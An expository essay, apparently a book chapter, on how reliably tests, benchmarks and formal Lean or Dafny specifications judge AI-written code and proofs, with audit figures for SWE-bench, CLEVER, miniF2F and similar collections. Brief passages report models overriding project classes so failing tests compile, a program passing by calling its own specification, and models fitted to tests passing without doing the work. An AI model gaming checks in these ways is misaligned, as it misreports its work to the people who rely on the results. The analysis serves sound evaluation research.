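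### Coverage and mutation testing

Developers commonly judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. The tests for $20 and $80 run both branches of `shipping`, so they reach 100% coverage without trying $50. Coverage doesn't depend on the expected results, so it would stay the same if someone deleted them. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 model-written tests and found 1,073 placeholders, whose checks were vacuous.

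Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, and counts how many of these "mutants" make at least one test fail. The tests for $20 and $80 would detect a mutant that swapped the 0 and the 5, but not one that changed 50 to 60. From the undetected mutant, the developer can see that the tests need a value between $50 and $60.

But a mutation tool treats the existing program as correct. In the shop example, one mutant changes `>` to `>=`, which is the correction the function needs. The test that records the bug fails on this mutant, and the tool counts that as a success. A perfect mutation score therefore shows that the tests detect changes in the code's behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

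In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) evaluated coverage and mutation score on faulty programs written by five models. They excluded faults that almost any test exposes, leaving 6,066 harder ones. From a large pool of model-written tests, they then drew suites that matched the whole pool's coverage or mutation score. The inputs in these suites made the faulty program behave wrongly for 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but the tests detected only 1% to 2%. The expected results were usually wrong or too loose to reveal the problem, so improving them would have helped much more than improving the inputs.

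Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and asked models to write new expected results from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average for the suites chosen by mutation score, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. It did not improve for the suites chosen by coverage.

### Tests written from the requirement

Hiding the code makes models follow the requirement more closely. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real Java bugs, without the code, and the expected results in their tests agreed more with the requirement than with the program. But a model can misread a requirement or make an arithmetic mistake, and then its test rejects correct programs.

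Machine-written unit tests often reject correct code. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, and about seven in ten suites contained a wrong expected result. The same suites rejected nearly all of the wrong solutions, but this isn't reassuring, since a suite that rejects almost everything will reject most wrong solutions too.

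A program has to pass every test in a suite, so a single wrong expected result is enough to reject a correct program. If each expected result has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a suite of 20 tests accepts a correct program only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% each, it does so 82% of the time. Adding tests makes a suite more likely to catch incorrect programs, but also more likely to reject correct ones.

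Some expected results are close to right but require too much precision. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examined tests that had rejected models' own programs. In one set, 49 of 69 expected values matched the reference program's output, and in another, 44 of 58 did. One mismatch came from a test that required the fractional part of 123.000001 to be exactly 0.000001. Computers store such numbers with tiny rounding errors, so a correct program can fail this test. These rates come from disputed cases, so the share of correct values among all model-written tests could be higher.

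Running each test suite on a program known to be correct, and discarding any suite that rejects it, removes most of the bad suites. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, this cut false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected 83–100% of wrong solutions. However, the check requires a correct program, which is usually what the user asked for, so it is more useful when many attempts at the same task will follow, as in a benchmark or in training.

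Another check needs only the old code. When a model fixes a bug and writes tests for the fix, those tests should fail on the code from before the fix. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) run this check automatically in *Introducing FrontierCode*. It rejects tests that treat the old bug as correct behaviour, but it accepts tests that require some new wrong behaviour, because those also fail on the old code.

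A reviewer may also have to confirm that the tests run the real code. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that when tests didn't compile, models sometimes added classes that overrode the project's existing code instead of fixing the test. It also found that about half of the tests from a simple generator passed.

### When tests became the standard for models

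Developers have measured models' programming ability with test suites for years, and have repeatedly had to fix the suites. HumanEval, an early benchmark, has 164 short Python problems. In 2023 the EvalPlus project greatly enlarged HumanEval's test suite because wrong programs were passing the original tests. Hamidi and colleagues used the enlarged version and still added tests to expose subtler faults.

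SWE-bench Verified had the opposite fault. Its 500 problems come from real issues in 12 Python projects, and a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

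| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand particular implementation details | 49 | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't mention |
| The tests check behaviour the description doesn't ask for | 26 | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 problems. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so most of their remaining failures may have been due to flawed problems.

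Tests that are too strong also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

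OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken ones. Engineers, five to a task, found 249. The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that were too weak, which was their most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones.

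### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A project's maintainers may reject a change even if it passes sound tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

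Some refusals were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models were no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would. Expert review also seems inconsistent, since these maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that had once been good enough to merge.

METR also looked for false rejections and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's much higher figure is consistent with this, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed and counted faulty tests even if a particular attempt would have failed anyway.

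FrontierCode tries to put a maintainer's whole judgment into a form that a machine can apply. Lu and colleagues combine ordinary tests, automatic limits on which files a change may touch, and a model's assessment of readability. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. In one task, a model had to send every warning through a new function called LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But a later edit to LOG_WARNING wouldn't affect the remaining lines, so the maintainers' criteria block the change.

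Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. These are weighted scores, so they don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

Cognition also grades "thoroughness", which is whether the model meets requirements that the request doesn't state but a good developer would infer. If a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the model should fix both. OpenAI's audits, however, counted tests for unstated requirements as faults. The two cases differ in whether a competent developer could reasonably have inferred the requirement, and somebody who knows the project has to decide that for every criterion. Stating every requirement in the request would avoid this judgment, but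 the person writing it would have to do much of the developer's thinking.

Experts spent more than 40 hours on this work for each of the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, which adds up to over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Cognition can reuse the tasks for every new model it tests, but a company that wants one change to its own software has no similar way to reuse the work.

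### Untried inputs

Even if every expected result in a test suite is right, passing the suite doesn't prove that code is correct on inputs the suite doesn't include. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that no finite effort to improve a suite can make passing it a general guarantee of correctness. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

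Random testing can give a statistical guarantee instead. If a program passes n tests on randomly chosen inputs, its failure rate on inputs chosen the same way is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 passes put the rate below about 0.1%. This can be enough for a photo filter, but not for software that attackers will search for a single failing input. The bound also holds only if the program wasn't fitted to the tests, and a model trained on them may learn to pass without doing the task.

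Proofs cover every input, but switching to them doesn't solve the oracle problem. The programmer Luu found that agents told to use a particular testing technique mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, and that agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties.

Tests also have some practical advantages over proofs. They work in any programming language and take almost no compute to run. They can measure speed and memory use, which the specifications for Breen and colleagues' verified programs left out. People who can't program can also read them. A shop manager who couldn't follow a loop invariant can tell at once whether a $50 order should ship free, and can approve or correct that example.

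The oracle problem is also much easier when a trusted program already gives the right answers. Cognition describes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The checker runs both programs on the same networks, compares the results, and requires the new program to be at least 5,000 times as fast. No expert has to work out the expected results, so only computing time limits how many networks it can test.

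## Errors in specifications that experts wrote and reviewed

Few tasks come with a trusted program that already gives the right answers, so a person usually has to write the specification, or at least read and approve it. Every output that passes the checker then depends on that person's judgment. In five recent audits of specifications that people had mostly written or reviewed, the share with faults ranged from 14% to more than 60%.

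### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

The most careful of these projects is AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 theorem statements in Lean, presented in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). Each statement comes from a different paper in the Annals, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team, which included Buzzard, wrote the statements by hand over ten months and left the proofs to others. Team members then reviewed every statement for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and misreadings of the paper.

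After this review they had Claude Fable 5 audit every file, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption it needed | 7 |
| The Lean statement contained a mistake | 11 |

After specialists had written and reviewed the statements, 22% were still wrong. The team fixed every error before release, and nobody has found another misformalization since.

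The 50 papers were also easier to state than most. Browning and colleagues read all 207 papers that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026 and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean:

| Difficulty | Papers | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has every definition) | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 |
| 5 (the definitions would take a major research project) | 30 | 0 |

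The scale measures how hard a theorem is to state, not how hard it is to prove. Several of the theorems are easy to state but rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. For these theorems, a specification saves a great deal of reading. But 130 of the 207 papers have a difficulty of 3 or more, and for many of them someone would first have to build and review whole areas of missing definitions. The error rate for those papers would probably be higher than 22%, because each new definition could contain a mistake.

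### Gaps in the published theorems

The seven papers with missing assumptions had already passed the journal's own review. Human reviewers on the AnnalsChallenge team had caught slips in two more, which makes nine papers out of 50. Browning and colleagues describe nearly all the slips as trivial:

- A theorem about random polynomials is false for degree 2, so it needs the condition that the degree is at least 3.
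- A theorem about a set of numbers needs the set to be nonempty.
- An inequality involves the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1. The logarithm is then 0 and the inequality fails.
- A definition refers to the "least real number" with some property where it should refer to the greatest.

A mathematician reading the paper supplies the missing condition, often without noticing. Lean doesn't add it, so a faithful copy of the printed theorem is false and no correct proof can pass. Filling such gaps helps specialists read papers, but it may also make them poor at finding these errors. Even people translating each theorem symbol by symbol caught the slips in only two of the nine papers.

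Authors and referees missed a misstated theorem in 18% of these papers, and specialists missed a mistake of their own in 22% of the Lean versions. The comparison is rough and the sample is small, but experts seem to make errors about as often in Lean as in ordinary mathematical writing. The errors in Lean matter more because a checker applies the statement exactly as written.

Some ambiguities can't be settled by reading the paper. A "solution" to a differential equation can mean a smooth function or one of several weaker notions, and papers don't always make clear which is meant. Browning and colleagues thank 12 authors for answering questions about their work, so validation sometimes required help from the person who had proved the theorem.

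### Corrections to Formal Conjectures

Formal Conjectures is a larger collection of theorem statements, covering both open and solved problems. Google DeepMind released it in May 2025, and outside contributors have helped expand it. Outside specialists audited the first batch, and every contribution must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most of the recent ones involve AI tools.

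Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, sort the collection's misformalizations into three levels. At the translation level, the original wording was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version misstated it. At the underspecified level, the original was accurate but left out details. At the source level, the original wording was not what its author intended. They classified 291 faults that contributors had fixed:

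| Level | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 252 (87%) | A definition required too many coefficients of a polynomial to be odd |
| Underspecified | 23 (8%) | The Lean version covered every N, but the source meant every sufficiently large N |
| Source | 16 (5%) | A 1969 paper left out an "at most" that a 1968 paper had included |

A translation error can look natural, as the polynomial example shows. The definition required every coefficient to be odd, matching the English description. In Mathlib, however, the polynomial x + 1 has coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the highest power.

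A Lean expert can fix most translation errors without knowing much about the subject. Underspecification and source errors are rarer, but fixing them requires someone who knows the subject. Fixing them sometimes improves the original problem statement too. Repeated attempts to state Erdős Problem 978 in Lean showed that the English version needed several extra conditions, which its published wording now includes.

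Two teams' counts of the errors differ. Firsching and colleagues report 291 fixes and 7,559 statements, whereas Browning and colleagues reported 511 fixes and 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026. The 7,559 statements include 2,144 tests and 608 supporting results, which the project's website hides by default. Excluding these leaves 4,807, and growth during October may explain some of the remaining difference. Growth can't explain the difference in fixes, because the later count is smaller. The two teams probably defined a fix differently.

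Dividing the number of fixes by the number of statements gives 4% on one set of figures and 14% on the other. A direct audit supports the higher rate. Firsching and colleagues had people and models recheck a fixed sample of 100 statements from an early version and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Nearly half of the sample was tests and supporting results, so the rate for research problems alone could differ.

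### Erdős Problem 124

One of the collection's problems, Erdős Problem 124, became well known in November 2025, when an AI system solved it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Problem 124 starts with a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each of these and adding the reciprocals gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. If the total is at least 1, can every large enough number be written as a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power at most once? For example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7.

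The problem has two versions. In the easier one, each chosen number may also contribute a 1, its zeroth power. In the harder one, the sum may use only powers above some cutoff, which excludes those 1s, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, and within hours it found a short proof of the easier version.

In the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in two little-known collections published in 1997. But a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder version, and the new proof did not appear to help with that. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down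 wrongly, but called this pure speculation.

Others were more definite, though they disagreed about who had made the mistake. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the statement a misformalization. Firsching and colleagues describe a different mistake, which the formalizer made. The Lean statement had an extra condition that nobody intended, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

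These accounts can be reconciled. The formalizer copied the easier version from a published source, and the formalizer's own mistake did not affect the result. If Erdős meant the harder version, the Lean statement was still a misformalization in Firsching and colleagues' sense, but the error came from the source.

An expert could have found the weakness only by comparing the Lean code with the 1996 paper, or by working on the problem enough to notice how easy it was. Comparing the code with the 1997 text would not have revealed it. Bloom had posted the problem without trying to solve it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with only the easier one.

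### Faults in half of a programming benchmark

The specifications of short programs are no less prone to error. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, each with a human-written reference specification in Lean. A model has to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the CLEVER benchmark to three AI agents and investigated the tasks that the agents reported as impossible. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

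Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 had errors in the use of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". A specification for finding the largest number in a list could go wrong like this:

```
numbers ≠ [] ∧ IsLargest result numbers    -- wrong
numbers ≠ [] → IsLargest result numbers    -- right
```

The first line requires the list not to be empty, which no program can control, so every possible result fails if a user supplies an empty list. The second line requires the largest number only when there is one. Another 12 problems had errors in the order of operations, like a missing pair of brackets in arithmetic. In 21, the author had misinterpreted the English description.

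Many HumanEval problems need only a few lines of Python, so difficult subject matter can't explain these faults. An expert may understand a problem perfectly and still miss one wrong symbol in the specification.

Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that provably satisfied 34 of them. An earlier study that used automated tests had flagged just 18 of the 161 problems.

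The faults made the models look worse than they were. Opus 4.6 produced proven programs for 65% of all the problems, but for 90% of those whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound. Two of the remaining problems were impossible because they required settling open conjectures, one of which was the Collatz conjecture.

Another 13 problems had a sound reference but an English description with more than one reasonable reading. A model that chose a different reading from the author's failed, even though its specification was defensible. Neither the author nor the model had made an error in Lean, so checking the code more carefully would not have helped.

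### Two benchmarks that researchers relied on

ProofNet contains 371 undergraduate exercises with Lean statements. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found mistakes in 118 of them (31.8%) in the published Lean 4 versions. Other researchers had translated these versions from the original Lean 3 code with few changes, so many of the mistakes were probably in the original.

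Even audits of specifications contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a ProofNet exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, whose Lean statement omits "finite-dimensional". They are right about the omission but wrong that the theorem requires the condition. The proof needs only a complement to one subspace, and subspaces have complements in infinite-dimensional spaces too. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

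miniF2F is a set of 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions, that researchers have used to compare automatic provers since 2021. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had been impossible to prove. A recent effort by other researchers had found and fixed only five such problems.

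Ospanov and colleagues classed many more statements, 81 in total, as excessively simplified, often because the Lean version left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption. The benchmark's validation half contains 36 of these. The prover Goedel-V2 solved 86% of them in their original form and 53% after they were corrected. Impossible problems lower a prover's score and simplified ones raise it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel and the total can look plausible. Goedel-V2's score on the test half fell from 82% to 74% after the corrections.

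The corrected benchmark may still contain errors. Ospanov and colleagues supply a formal proof for every problem in it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues later reported eight mechanically proven faults in each of its two versions, including three counterexamples. A statement with a counterexample can't have a proof, so either one of the teams is wrong or they examined different files.

The five audits compare as follows:

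| Collection | What it contains | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures (sample) | 100 research problems, textbook results and tests | at least 14% |
| AnnalsChallenge | 50 research theorems | 22% |
| ProofNet | 371 undergraduate exercises | 32% |
| CLEVER | 161 short programs | 50% |
| miniF2F | 488 mostly competition problems | more than 60% |

The auditors used different standards, and the miniF2F figure includes simplifications that may have been deliberate. Researchers are also more likely to audit a collection they already suspect. Even so, the two collections of research mathematics have the lowest error rates and the competition problems have the highest. Care seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the subject, but careful work takes a long time (ten months for 50 statements).

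### What people notice when they read

The audits show how many faults remained after people had finished, but not how many those people had caught. VeriContest, the benchmark of verified Rust programs, gives a rough estimate. Its expert reviewers caught at most 43% of the faulty specifications that either they or the later automated tests found.

Errors may survive expert review partly because specifications are hard to judge. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether sets of conditions would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. The conditions were written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that involve time, such as staying away from an opponent until some later event. Participants' average accuracy was 45%. They did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones because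 they tended to approve what they read. People who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident, and participants were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Mathematicians reading Lean in their own field would probably do better than this, since they know the subject and can test the statement as they read. But a tendency to approve is the worst bias for this job, because wrongly approving a weak specification lets through every bad output that satisfies it, while wrongly rejecting a good one causes some extra work.

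Experts who read outputs directly are not very reliable either. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. But that study measured disagreement about quality, while the VeriContest figure measures missed faults, so we can't tell from them whether experts review specifications or outputs more accurately. A fair test would have the same experts look for the same faults in both.

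### Correcting a specification once

One reply is that a faulty specification needs correcting only once, after which every later output benefits. Formal Conjectures provides good evidence for this. In 2026, its existing statements were used to confirm two major results in geometry and algebra, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. OpenAI's Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem also came from the collection, with changes only to labels, notation and similar details. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements for its 68-conjecture benchmark from Formal Conjectures, so Bloom had to review only the rest, which a model had translated.

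Reuse also helps people find faults. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements. A proof shows that a statement is true, but the statement may still be too weak. Whenever someone proves an open problem in Formal Conjectures, a person checks that the statement means what it should.

Faults that somebody finds take fairly little expert time to fix. In the first section's example, an expert spends 30 hours writing and validating a specification, and break-even is just under 17 outputs. If 22% of specifications later need a complete rewrite, which takes another 30 hours, the average time per specification rises to 36.6 hours and break-even rises to about 20 outputs. Even at CLEVER's rate of 50%, break-even is 25 outputs. After a rewrite, the checker can run again on all the old outputs without expert time.

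The calculation leaves out the harm that a fault does before anyone finds it. Researchers compared provers on miniF2F for about four years before Ospanov and colleagues published their corrections. Similar faults in a specification for software in use could have let wrong programs run for that long. Corrections also don't automatically reach old copies. Formal Conjectures never changes its numbered releases, so that scores stay comparable, and each fix appears only in the next release.

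The reply is also weakest for the most common kind of work. A specification for one change to one company's software may have a single author, one reviewer and no later users, unlike the statement of a famous problem.

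## Using machines to check the specification itself

A specification with one author, one reviewer and no later users has to be right from the start. Now that models write many specifications, validation time (V in the first section's formula) often accounts for most of the effort. Machines can also do part of the validation, though every method so far misses some kinds of fault.

### Small facts and quick proofs

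One way to check a new definition is to prove simple, well-known facts with it. For example, the faulty definition of an even number in the second section has n = k instead of n = k + k, which makes every number even. A test that 4 is even would pass, but a test that 3 is not even would fail because no proof of it exists. A definition therefore needs tests of what it should exclude as well as what it should include.

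*Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to supply such tests with every new definition, and 98% of the tests in the collection already have a proof. Lean checks the proofs, but somebody has to think of the right cases. Tests of a definition also can't reveal that a theorem using it lacks a condition.

An automated prover can check a whole theorem statement by briefly trying to prove it and to refute it. If either attempt quickly succeeds on a supposedly hard problem, someone has probably misstated the problem. For example, the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers has a one-line proof, and Fermat's Last Theorem without the "≠ 0" conditions has a one-line counterexample. The check takes no expert time unless the prover succeeds. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, ran four of Lean's standard automatic tactics on 200 research-level statements, and the tactics neither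 proved nor refuted any of them.

But a wrongly formalized statement can still be hard to prove or disprove. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in a fixed sample from Formal Conjectures, even with its larger search budget, though a later audit found four that were impossible to prove as written. A stronger prover would expose more such errors, but it would also solve more correctly stated problems, and a person has to tell the two apart. The maintainers inspect AlphaProof's results by hand and find that the results mostly reveal misformalizations. Quick proofs are normal for easy lemmas and short programs, so they don't signal an error there.

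Mohammad and Sheikh test a formal statement by its consequences. A model reads the English theorem and lists facts that should and should not follow from it, and Lean's tactics spend up to 30 seconds checking each one. For example, the extreme value theorem should imply that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 never exceeds some fixed bound. The version with swapped quantifiers does not help prove this. The method caught 89.6% of statements with known errors, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, while a model judge caught 63.3%.

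The time limit matters because "A implies B" holds whenever B is true, regardless of A. A powerful prover could therefore "derive" the bound from the swapped version, or from 1 + 1 = 2, by ignoring the premise and proving the bound from scratch. For the same reason, any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so a proof that two formal statements are equivalent is informative only if the prover had to use one to prove the other. As provers improve, these checks will need tighter restrictions. Program specifications mostly avoid the problem, because two of them are equivalent only if they accept the same outputs for every input.

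### Comparing independent translations

Suppose a model translates a request into a specification twice, and a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This is evidence that both are right, but its strength depends on how often the model errs. Let e be the chance that a translation is wrong, and s the chance that two wrong translations are wrong in the same way. If errors occur independently, the share of agreements that are wrong is

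e²s / [(1 − e)² + e²s]

With s at 25%, 0.3% of agreements are wrong when e is 10%, but 58% are when e is 70%. Agreement is therefore least useful for the hard requests that most need checking. In practice, errors are also correlated, because a misleading sentence in the request affects both translations.

The two translations must also start from the original request. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the numerical entry rules of clinical trials into Dafny specifications and another write programs to satisfy them. When both worked from the same list of extracted rules, 50 of 52 programs verified at the first attempt, but the models had no real chance to disagree. When each worked from the original text, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. Some of the disagreement came from Maji's instructions, which told one copy to follow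 the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. In a different pairing, one program passed by calling the specification it was supposed to satisfy.

Another approach is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. An expert can read the translation, or a model can formalize it again and a solver can compare the two formal versions. The solver comparison detects unstable translations, but it will miss a specification that is wrong but clearly written, because both versions will be the same. Expert review depends on an accurate back-translation. If a model translates Lean's whole-number 1/2 as "one half", the expert won't learn that Lean evaluates it to 0.

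### Two contrasting languages

Dai and colleagues try to reduce the chance that two translations share a mistake. In one of their examples, the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification 5 times. Eight times it wrote the same wrong specification, which allowed −1 as the answer for every list, so a vote among the 30 would choose the wrong one.

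Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten ordinary specifications for the task.
2. A program cuts these into fragments in two different ways and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two small formal languages. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each specification has a different structure in each language.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, working from the original request.
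4. A solver looks for pairs, one from each language, that are equivalent. Only specifications in such a pair pass.

The model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other, so it has to work out again how to express the request. This reduced shared mistakes slightly. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time, compared with 25% for pairs in one ordinary language. On harder problems, the rate was 6%, compared with 10%.

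The table compares the methods on short problems (HumanEval+) and harder ones (LiveCodeBench). A specification counts as right if it accepts every correct output tested and rejects every faulty program. The first two columns are averages over three model settings.

| Method | Accepted specifications that are right, short | Same, harder | Tasks with an accepted specification, short | Same, harder |
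|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32% | 19% | – | – |
| Round trip through English | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Majority vote | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Contrasting languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

The model's starting specifications included a correct one for only 39% of the short tasks and 13% of the harder ones. Voting and round trips accepted a specification for many more tasks, so many of those they accepted must have been wrong. Contrasting languages accept far fewer specifications, but they leave 91% of the harder tasks to a person, and about four in ten of the specifications they accept are still wrong. Dai and colleagues used two small models, this one and GPT-5.4 mini. By the formula above, agreement would be much stronger evidence with models that are usually right.

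Disagreement between specifications can also show where a problem statement is incomplete. In one problem, the task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The statement omits the case where the word to be rotated is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false" for that case, while all ten in the other language required "true". Neither answer is a mistake, and the comparison produced a question that the user could answer in seconds.

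### Right outputs and altered outputs

Most of the checks so far compare one formal statement with another. A specification can also be tested on examples. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defines a measure with two parts:

- The specification should accept every input-output pair known to be correct.
- It should reject the pair once someone alters the output. Its score is the share of altered pairs it rejects.

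Suppose a function has to return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. One of the specifications that Lahiri tested requires only that the result be at least as large as every difference. In Python, that is the first line below, and the second line supplies what is missing:

```
all(result >= abs(x - y) for x in given for y in given)
any(result == abs(x - y) for x in given for y in given)
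```

For the list [2, 9, 4], the right output is 7. Adding and subtracting 1 and 2, and trying 0, gives five altered outputs:

| Output | First line only | Both lines |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | accepts | accepts |
| 0 | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 6 | rejects | rejects |
| 8 | accepts | rejects |
| 9 | accepts | rejects |

The first line scores 3 out of 5, and both lines together score 5 out of 5. The altered outputs that the first line alone wrongly accepts are all too large, which points to the missing requirement. If someone had written `>` instead of `>=`, the specification would have failed the first part of the measure by rejecting 7.

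People had labelled the one-line specification "strong", along with the earlier one for the common elements of two lists. Lahiri's tool showed that neither was strong. It also found mistakes in the examples, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. But it could process only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, partly because the verifier handles recursive definitions poorly, even on a single example.

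*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to preconditions. A precondition should accept inputs that the program handles and reject those that make it fail. Scoring preconditions separately from postconditions helps because the two can need opposite repairs. In one example, a specification for swapping the case of a letter had a precondition that was too strong and a postcondition that was too weak. Of the specifications that a verifier accepted, only 35.6% both accepted most correct outputs and rejected most altered ones. When coding agents received the scores as feedback, they wrote specifications that met this standard for more tasks.

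The measure is still a rough substitute for an expert. Its result matched the judgment two human raters agreed on for 67 of 100 specifications. It also depends heavily on the choice of altered outputs, as Bai and colleagues' harder tests showed. If a request has several right answers, an altered output may also be right. Someone also has to supply the right outputs, which Misu and colleagues get by running a program known to be correct.

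*MutDafny* (2025) applies mutation testing to specifications by altering the program instead of its output. If the verifier accepts an altered program, or mutant, the specification may be too weak. But 2 of the 33 mutants of a method that Misu and colleagues describe behave exactly like the original, so the verifier would accept them even with a perfect specification.

### Audits by models

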